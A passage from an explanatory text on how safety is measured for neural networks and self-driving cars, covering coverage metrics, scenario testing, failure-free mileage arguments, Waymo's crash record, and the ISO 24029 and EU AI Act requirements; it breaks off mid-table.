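Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that tells cars from faces. If one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, random photographs will seldom activate both at once, so testers may never find out that the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. However, the formula counts each neuron separately. A photograph of a red car and one of an ordinary face would together cover both neurons without testing a red nose.

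Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) rescaled neuron outputs to run from 0 to 1. Across eight networks, their original images covered an average of 86% of neurons with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

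They then tested whether raising neuron coverage finds more faults. They modified two attacks, one of them projected gradient descent, to activate neurons more evenly, and produced 2,095 sets of 100 altered images. For each network, attack and threshold, they compared neuron coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher.

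This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about test sets collected in other ways, because a search that must also activate more neurons is less able to fool the network. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage objective to 35% when that objective had the most weight.

Pei and colleagues' program found thousands of errors in 15 networks while both raising neuron coverage and searching directly for images on which similar networks disagreed. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage testing probably succeeds because of such searches for errors, not because of the coverage.

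Later measures describe a network's activity in more detail. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others compare the network's activity on the tests with its activity on the training data. NLC, a measure from 2023, is based on how widely neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can reduce this spread. If a neuron's outputs on two tests are +10 and −10, their variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's developers avoid such drops by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

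Kim and colleagues argue that a test set's coverage differs from its ability to reveal faults. By one measure of variety, 40 images could represent a standard set of 10,000. A network with 94% accuracy would make about 600 errors on the full set but probably only two or three on the 40 images.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found a similar difference in language models. In most of their set-ups, coverage reflected how varied the test inputs were, but inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with noise. These measures can help a tester notice a repetitive test set, but they are a poor guide to whether it will find errors.

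### Conditions in the operational design domain

A carmaker can instead list the conditions in which the car is meant to work, called its operational design domain, and check that the tests include each one. The car industry often does this with classification trees. An engineer splits the domain into factors such as weather and light, splits each factor into classes, and picks one class per factor for each test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that these domains are complex enough to need more general tools than trees.

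Suppose the list has four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and three kinds of road. Four drives can cover all ten conditions:

| Drive | Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Motorway |
| 2 | Rain | Dusk | Town |
| 3 | Fog | Night | Country |
| 4 | Snow | Day | Town |

Coverage of the conditions is 100%, but the drives include only 4 of the 36 combinations. Nobody has driven in rain at night.

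Measured coverage also depends on where the engineer draws the boundaries between classes. If fog is a single class, one drive in 165-metre visibility covers it. In Panwar and colleagues' simulated fog, a detector's score at 50 metres was less than half its score at 165 metres, so that drive would miss most of the fog's effect on the detector. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), safety guidelines require well-defined coverage of the domain but leave these boundaries to industry-specific standards or expert judgment.

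Averaging scores across features can hide a gap in coverage. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods for generating test scenarios on six equally weighted features, such as road types and the presence of vulnerable road users, each scored from 0.1 to 1. A method with full marks on five features and the lowest mark for vulnerable road users would still score 85%, although it would be of little use for testing whether a car stops for pedestrians.

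### Scenarios and their parameters

Besides conditions such as rain and darkness, a test has to specify what the other road users do. Engineers describe this with what *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls "logical scenarios", which define a type of situation but leave some numbers open. For example, a slower car may move into the lane ahead, with a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 10 metres per second. Each test uses one specific gap and speed difference.

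If one test is enough to count the scenario as covered, it can be counted even when some permitted combinations of speed difference and gap lead to a collision. Suppose the tested car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the slower car keeps its speed. With a speed difference of v, the tested car needs a gap of 0.5v + v²/10 metres to avoid a collision, which is 15 metres at the highest speed difference. About 5% of the permitted combinations lead to a collision. Five tests of randomly chosen combinations would all pass about 77% of the time.

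Testers can reduce this risk by dividing the ranges into cells and testing each cell. The annexes to ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard on driving scenarios, include methods for dividing the test space and varying the parameters. They also address whether the traffic data are sufficient to set the ranges. If nobody recorded a car cutting in less than 8 metres ahead, a range taken from the recordings would leave out the most dangerous cases.

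The catalogue of scenarios can also be incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures proposed by de Gelder and colleagues that help to separate these problems. One is the share of the operational design domain that recorded scenarios cover, and the other is the share of driving data that the catalogue covers. If a catalogue's 20 scenarios describe only 70% of recorded driving, a tester who covers all 20 can report 100% coverage of the catalogue, even though it leaves out 30% of recorded driving.

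### Combinations of conditions

Ten factors with five values each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At the pace of Fremont's track tests, about 25 runs in half a day, testing them all would take more than 500 years.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from two different factors occurs in at least one test. The ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of these value pairs, so at least 25 tests are needed.

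Twenty-five tests are not quite enough for ten factors, because they would have to contain every pair of values exactly once. For each factor, any given test would have to share its value with four other tests. None of those tests could match it on two factors, because that pair of values would then occur twice. Ten factors would therefore require 40 other tests, but there are only 24. The true minimum is somewhat higher than 25, though still tiny compared with the 9,765,625 possible combinations.

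Pairwise testing leaves most combinations of three or more conditions untested. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 possible triples of values, and each test covers 120 of them. A set of 40 tests therefore covers at most 4,800 triples, or 32%. If a car fails only when rain, darkness and a dirty lens occur together, the set may well miss the failure. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests.

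Even a covered pair has been tested little. In a set of 40 tests, each pair of values occurs 1.6 times on average, with one or two combinations of values for the other eight factors. The car may pass with those combinations and fail with others, or pass once by luck.

Pairs are still a considerable improvement on single conditions. Berghoff and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, for example, revealed failures that occurred only when two changes were combined. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for measuring coverage in simulated driving, includes pairs because driving failures often come from interactions between the context and what the road users do. It combines the two kinds of coverage as

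coverage = α · (average coverage of single factors) + (1 − α) · (coverage of pairs),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 and the average can give some factors more weight than others. With α at 0.5, tests that cover every single condition but only 40% of the pairs score 70%. Tests that cover 70% of each get the same score, so a tester should report the two parts separately.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

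The engineers whom Song and colleagues interviewed knew of no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. Some relied partly on experience. Two also considered whether enough driving data had accumulated and whether the car kept behaving as expected over the distance driven.

Statistics offers a more formal way to measure how often new situations still turn up. Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 encounters with other road users and sorts them into kinds, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is

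(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of encounters) = 40/10,000 = 0.4%.

Removing one of the 10,000 encounters at random shows why. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if the encounter was one of the 40 whose kind appeared only once, which has a probability of 0.4%. By contrast, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out that an estimate that gives each kind its observed share of the encounters leaves no probability for unseen kinds.

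Alan Turing developed this approach while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing and cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n for n observations. With 10,000 encounters, that allows a typical error of up to one percentage point, which is larger than the 0.4% estimate. A closer approximation of the error also uses the number of kinds seen twice. With 20 such kinds, the typical error is about 0.1 points.

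The estimate assumes that the chance of meeting each kind stays the same and that the encounters are independent. It also applies only to places and times like those sampled, so encounters recorded in one city in summer give no information about snow. Böhme compares the problem to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh.

The estimate also depends on how the encounters are sorted. Merging the 40 rare kinds into 20 pairs of similar situations leaves no kind that appears exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero even though the roads are the same. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the opposite effect in recordings of human movement from wearable sensors. Its measure includes situations with too few examples as well as those with none. Splitting 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78 categories and left a larger share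 of the recordings in poorly covered ones.

Pal and colleagues also report that 95% of 275 hospital admissions had a diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times, close to the share in a finely divided set of wearable data. They take this agreement as evidence of a general pattern, but they chose how finely to divide the wearable data, and a coarser division would have given a smaller share. They also used observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate, so their figures give no weight to diagnoses absent from the data.

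A low chance of meeting something new doesn't mean a low chance of failure. Böhme argues that if no test has failed, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper limit on the probability of an input that causes an error, but this can't be right for every way of sorting encounters into kinds. A tester who put all 10,000 encounters into one kind would get a limit of zero, even if the car failed once in every 20,000 encounters. Calculating how many failure-free miles show that a car is safe is a separate problem.

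### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Some new situations are harmless, while others make the car do something dangerous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, considers both whether a situation is new and whether it is dangerous. It covers hazards caused by a function's inadequate specification or performance, such as a detector missing pedestrians in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that the ISO 26262 series covers.

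The standard divides scenarios into four classes. The examples here are hypothetical.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car slows down correctly in heavy rain | Engineers know that the car misses pedestrians in low sun |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a carnival float, but the car would stop for it | Nobody has noticed that a striped fence makes the car brake hard |

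A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour, so its class depends on the car. A fence that is hazardous for one car may be harmless for a car with different software, and a software update can move a scenario from one class to another. Testing turns unknown scenarios into known ones. Engineers can then make a known hazardous scenario safe by changing the car or restricting where it drives. The goal, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), is to make the class of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible.

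*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) distinguishes the number of scenarios in a class from the risk they pose. Suppose 900 unknown hazardous scenarios each occur once in ten million hours of driving, and another occurs once in 10,000 hours. Finding and fixing the 900 rare ones removes 99.9% of the scenarios but less than half of the dangerous encounters. Carmakers therefore also have to consider how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. For unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 requires statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

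### From full coverage to a claim of safety

A carmaker might argue that its tests cover the domain and the car passed every test, so the car is safe in the domain. This conclusion needs three further premises:

- The listed factors include everything that matters.
- A car that passes at the tested points also passes between them.
- The conditions on the road match the stated domain.

Such lists can omit conditions that matter, like the repeating patterns that confuse stereo cameras. An engineer who lists weather, light and road type could test every combination without driving past a striped fence. The Good–Turing estimate wouldn't reveal the omission, because streets with and without a striped fence would count as the same kind of situation.

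Failures can reveal missing factors. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes a method that adds a new condition to its model of what causes failures when a detector fails unusually often in a certain type of scene. A carmaker could discover the fence problem this way, but only after some failures had occurred, and only if its data recorded what was beside the road.

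There is also reason to doubt that a neural network's behaviour is smooth between tested points. Pei and colleagues found that a steering network correctly turned left on an image of a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. A tester who had used only the brighter image to cover "daylight" would have missed this. Finer classes may not solve the problem, because *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that neuron-based measures define.

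Some behaviour is regular enough that testers can draw conclusions about untested points. In the example of the slower car, a larger gap can only make braking easier, so a pass at 20 metres also covers 30 metres, provided that the car detects the other vehicle equally well at both distances. For perception, testers can draw random points within each combination of conditions, which avoids assuming that performance varies smoothly between points. If 300 random runs all pass, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that combination is below about 1%. Testing the 25 combinations of five fog levels and five light levels this way takes 7,500 runs, which is feasible, but testing all 9,765,625 combinations would take 2.9 billion.

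The stated domain can also differ from real road conditions, even when the labels seem accurate. At the rain facility that Xia and colleagues measured, the "drizzle" setting produced more than twice as much rain on some paths as on others. A test there may count as covering drizzle without showing how the car performs in real drizzle. Engineers can also misjudge how often conditions occur together if they treat related conditions as independent. Suppose it rains during 10% of driving and spray from other vehicles hits the camera during 5%. Multiplying the two gives rain and spray together during 0.5% of driving. If spray occurs only when it rains, the true figure is 5%, ten times as high.

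Carmakers can measure these frequencies with data from cars already on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that, under ISO 21448, they also monitor after release whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. If they find cases that the tests missed, they can add tests or narrow the domain. But a narrower domain protects people only if the car recognises when it is leaving that domain. A car approved for visibility above 100 metres has to detect when fog reduces visibility to that limit, so its tests need to include fog with visibility above and below 100 metres.

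## How much failure-free testing proves

A carmaker that can't list every dangerous situation can still drive its cars a long way and count the failures. If there are none, the distance sets an upper limit on how often the cars fail.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a car fails with probability p on each trial, such as a mile of driving, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs so many trials that a car failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

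(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and the bottom is very close to −p when p is small, so

n ≈ 3/p.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. With p at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, 3/p is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance has changed little since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The highest of these rates would lower the requirement to 214 million miles.

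The 275 million miles are a minimum because they allow no deaths. A fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with two needs 578 million. A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the zero-death test. With half the human death rate, it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and with a tenth of the human rate, it has a 74% chance.

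Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To get within 20% of the true rate, a tester has to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, by the same kind of calculation.

### Which miles count

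The rule assumes independent trials, but all the cars in a fleet run the same software and often drive in the same weather. Suppose the cars can't handle ice storms, which hit their city one winter in ten. Two winters of testing amount to only two trials of that fault, whether the fleet drives one million miles or 275 million. There is an 81% chance that neither winter has an ice storm and the fault stays hidden.

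The test miles also have to resemble the miles driven in use. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read off Kalra and Paddock's graph that crash rates could be compared after a million miles, which a hundred cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human fleet. As with the sign reader that was less accurate at night, a car's average depends on its mix of conditions. If a car has 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles by day and 4 by night, and a tenth of its test miles are at night, it averages 0.58, about half the human rate. If its customers do half their driving at night, it averages 2.1, almost twice the human rate.

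The third assumption is that the car stays the same. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that software changes can require renewed evidence. On the strictest reading, every update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, was driving over 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At 4 million miles a week, it would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles on one version. Engineers who found a dangerous fault during that time could not fix it without restarting the count.

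The 3/p rule doesn't distinguish between types of update. Most of the evidence from earlier testing probably still applies after a small update, such as a change to the passenger display. Retraining a neural network is harder to judge, because it can change outputs on images unrelated to the fault the engineers wanted to fix.

Moving a self-driving car to a new city changes the test conditions even if the software stays the same. On the streets where Waymo operates, the company's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Because the human crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco, a failure-free record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how the software would perform there.

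The rule also does not apply to deliberate attacks, because p, like a failure rate under random noise, is an average over situations that arise by chance. A pattern of stickers that never appears in 275 million miles of ordinary driving may still fool the car almost every time if someone puts it on a stop sign.

### Making rare events common

Most miles are uneventful, so a simulator can save time by producing dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does and then correcting the estimated crash rate for this. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. The car then crashes once in a million encounters on average, so a simulator with realistic traffic needs ten million encounters to produce about ten crashes.

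Now the tester makes half of all encounters cut-ins. In 2,000 encounters there are about 1,000 cut-ins and ten crashes. Cut-ins are 5,000 times too common, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is therefore 10/5,000 crashes in 2,000 encounters. This is still one in a million, with 1/5,000 of the testing.

In real traffic it is much harder to decide which moments to make more common. A program that learns by trial and error when to cut in will spend nearly all its training on moments that provide no information about crashes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes this problem and argues that the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as the events get rarer. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, addressed it by training the simulated drivers only on safety-critical moments.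 According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the method removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps events such as a driver running a red light.

Feng and colleagues tried this on highway and urban test tracks with a real automated vehicle surrounded by simulated ones. The evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speed-up applied to estimating the death rate, the 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

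Feng and colleagues describe the method as accelerating the test "without loss of unbiasedness", meaning that it produces the same result on average as a very long test in the same simulated traffic. This doesn't guarantee that the simulated traffic matches real traffic. If real drivers cut in once in 2,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, the estimate in the example is five times too low, and more runs won't correct it. They built their traffic from recordings of real driving, which helps with common behaviour, but recordings contain few examples of the rarest behaviour. Any remaining reality gap in the simulated parts of the test also affects the results.

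An unbiased estimate can also be badly wrong in a single test. Suppose the car has a second fault that makes it crash once in a million ordinary encounters, so its true crash rate is two in a million. The accelerated test includes only 1,000 ordinary encounters. In 999 of 1,000 such tests, none of these encounters ends in a crash, and the tester reports about one in a million. In the remaining test, one does, and it counts double because ordinary encounters are half as common in the test as in normal driving. The estimate then jumps to about 1,000 in a million. Over many tests, the estimates still average two in a million.

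Testers run this risk because they use stand-in models of a driving system to choose the dangerous moments, and the real car may have different weaknesses. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-ins and adjusts the mixture to fit the car under test, concentrating on the situations where the mixture and the car differ most. Its trials covered overtaking, a small part of driving.

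### Starting from earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car's safety before its first mile. A researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same engineers' mailing list, arguing that nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in advance. The group therefore used Bayes' rule to work out how much driving adds to that confidence.

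In a simple version, engineers assume that the car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and they are 90% sure that it is the lower one. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely at the lower rate. By Bayes' rule, they should be 95% sure after 36 million such miles, about an eighth of the distance that the 3/p rule requires.

But the saving comes from the starting assumptions. Engineers who began with 50% confidence would need 142 million miles. If the bad possibility were only 10% worse than human drivers, instead of twice as bad, those who began at 90% would need 69 million. A company that wants to launch early has an incentive to start high, so an outside assessor has to check what supports the 90%. According to the message, confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. The researchers' later work extends the method to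 changes in the car or in how people use it.

Insurers have a similar problem when a fleet moves to a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) approaches it with credibility weighting, an established actuarial method. In its simplest form,

estimate = Z · (rate in the new city) + (1 − Z) · (rate elsewhere), where Z = n/(n + k).

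Here n is the mileage in the new city, and k is smaller the more cities differ from one another. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere and 1.5 per million over its first 5 million miles in the new city. With k at 20 million miles, Z is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.84. With k at 5 million, Z is 0.5 and the estimate is 1.09. An insurer who has seen only a few cities can't know k very accurately, and if they set it too high, they could take a long time to recognize that a city is dangerous.

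### Counting smaller events

Smaller accidents are much more frequent than deaths, so testing their rate takes fewer failure-free miles. The last column shows the result of applying the 3/p rule to the rates that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
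| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applies this argument to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove autonomously with trained operators on board. That distance was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of minor events, but not in the rates of severe ones.

Near-collisions are even more frequent, but testers have to decide how close counts and what would have happened next. In Waymo's 2020 data, the only collision in which its car hit the vehicle ahead was simulated, after another driver had cut in and braked immediately. Counting such events makes a test that was meant to rely on the road depend partly on the simulator.

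A low rate of minor events shows that the death rate is low only if the ratio between the two stays fixed. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A self-driving car that avoided every car-park scrape but still crossed junctions at speed would have far fewer crashes than human drivers, yet might cause just as many deaths.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that, compared with average human drivers over the same distance in those places, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The newest peer-reviewed study by its researchers, published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and also found large reductions.

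The injury crashes break down as follows.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
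| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected with human drivers. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't show how often the other driver ran into the Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

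IIHS researchers judged from written reports which driverless Waymo crashes a person would have reported, and they counted 64. At the human rate, there would have been about 203. Errors of judgment are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 crashes.

The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest reduction in any city. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and a company's choice of which outcome to report can greatly change the headline figure.

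### Objections to the human baseline

Waymo takes its human baseline from police records and raises the injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. That estimate is national, and the true share may differ between cities. Even without this correction, which lowers the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

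Researchers can also make a misleading comparison if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make an average fleet look more than 70% worse than it is. Waymo uses the vehicle rate for both sides of the comparison.

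Some critics would prefer a stricter benchmark than the average driver, who may be drunk, tired or driving an old car without automatic braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles included a comparison with recent car models. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, nearly the same reductions as against all cars. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober and attentive drivers alone, so no comparable rate is available for them.

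Another possible baseline is professional drivers. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human-driven Uber cars and other ride-hail vehicles in San Francisco. It found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator.

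A Waymo without passengers has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury count. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

Matching the driving conditions is harder. Waymo restricts its human baseline to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow. The comparison also pools every software and hardware version since the service began, so a recent version could be worse than the average and the difference might not be visible in the total for some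 time.

The record also covers only Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file federal crash reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix of crash types can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

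### What remains open about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance would bring about three deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. It groups them with serious injuries, and its published reduction implies three crashes involving death or serious injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. Between zero and three of those crashes could have been fatal.

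The national rate is also a poor benchmark for this fleet. It includes freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers passenger cars on city streets. A fair test needs the rate at which human-driven cars are involved in fatal crashes on those streets.

The injury figures can't provide the answer either. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one, and Waymo has about 61. A fixed ratio would have implied an 82% reduction in serious crashes, but the actual reduction was 95%. For deaths, the same assumption could overestimate the reduction, and three crashes are too few to tell.

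Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The results are promising for crashes that people cause, but the simulations can't include fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

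The distance needed to show that the fleet's death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 depends on how much lower it is. If the true rate is 80% lower, the fleet has an 87% chance of at most two deaths in 578 million miles, which would be enough. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that distance about a year and a half after June 2026. If the true rate is only 20% lower, the fleet needs about 5 billion miles, or almost 23 more years at the same pace, and few of those miles would have been driven by the software then in use.

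## What standards and laws require

Standards and laws require evidence such as error rates on altered data, a few manoeuvres on a test track, or a written argument that the machine is safe. This evidence is less direct than 275 million failure-free miles, which no regulator requires from a carmaker before it sells a car. General rules for AI mostly concern data, while rules for cars and robots also require tests of real machines.

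### ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, including their stability. Its first part, a technical report from ISO (2021), sorts methods for testing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. Empirical methods, such as field trials, involve observing the system at work, so they come closest to the physical domain. The report gives an overview and imposes no requirements. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods.

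The draft of part 3 has more to say about what a developer must do, and when.

| Stage | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Inception | Specify the perturbations and their strength, and set thresholds for passing |
| Design and development | Describe the data, and set thresholds for any newly found risks |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the intended domain against its threshold |
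| Deployment | Check that new hardware or software hasn't pushed the network past a threshold |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and test against the same thresholds |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier tests, and record how the network and its domain have changed |

Most of these are requirements, but the deployment check is only a recommendation. A network that keeps learning in use needs tests on both the old and the new data, since it may get worse at the old task while learning the new one.

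A developer who limits how much accuracy may drop under difficult conditions also needs to set a minimum for accuracy itself. Suppose a company allows its sign reader to lose at most five percentage points of accuracy in fog. In validation, accuracy falls from 94% in clear air to 90% in fog, so the sign reader passes. After the company converts the network to 8-bit numbers, accuracy falls from 93% to 87%, and it fails. Some years later, when the cameras have aged, accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The sign reader passes again, although it now misreads a fifth of all signs in clear air.

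The draft sets no numerical thresholds. ISO tells developers to base thresholds on the task, the context and good practice, and to justify them in writing. Developers who set none at the start may set them during development, after measuring the network's baseline performance. This is practical because nobody knows in advance what a new network can achieve, but it also lets developers choose thresholds that the network already meets.

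ISO acknowledges that some methods have limits. It says that estimates of the smallest change that would alter a label should be used only to compare networks. Statistical tests can also miss sequences of actions that lead to a dangerous state, and the probability of those sequences is hard to estimate. The draft is therefore more useful for testing a sign reader on images than for testing a car in motion. ISO members finished voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, and no final version had appeared by June.

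### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the ISO standards, which are voluntary, the EU's AI Act is law. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers may use backup systems to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later training data.

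The article gives no metric or pass mark. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examined what the article's terms could mean. They read "as resilient as possible" as explaining what an appropriate level of robustness is. The phrase can't mean the highest level technically achievable, because the Act accepts some remaining risk and expects developers to balance its requirements against one another. "Consistently" might mean that performance varies little over time, but the Act doesn't define how much variation is too much.

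The Act also separates accidents, which it treats as a matter of robustness, from attacks, which it treats as cybersecurity. ISO's draft, by contrast, counts resistance to adversarial examples as robustness. The Act's division is awkward for the striped patterns that confuse stereo cameras. A machine that misjudges a distance because of a fence should have been "as resilient as possible", but if someone projects the same stripes on purpose, it need only be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the law is slightly stricter about accidents because developers have more control over them. That reason is weak here, because developers have no more control over other people's fences than over an attacker's projector.

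Whether a system passes can depend on the metric. Suppose a tester runs a pedestrian detector on 1,000 images, 50 of which show a person, and then repeats the test with fog added to the images.

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
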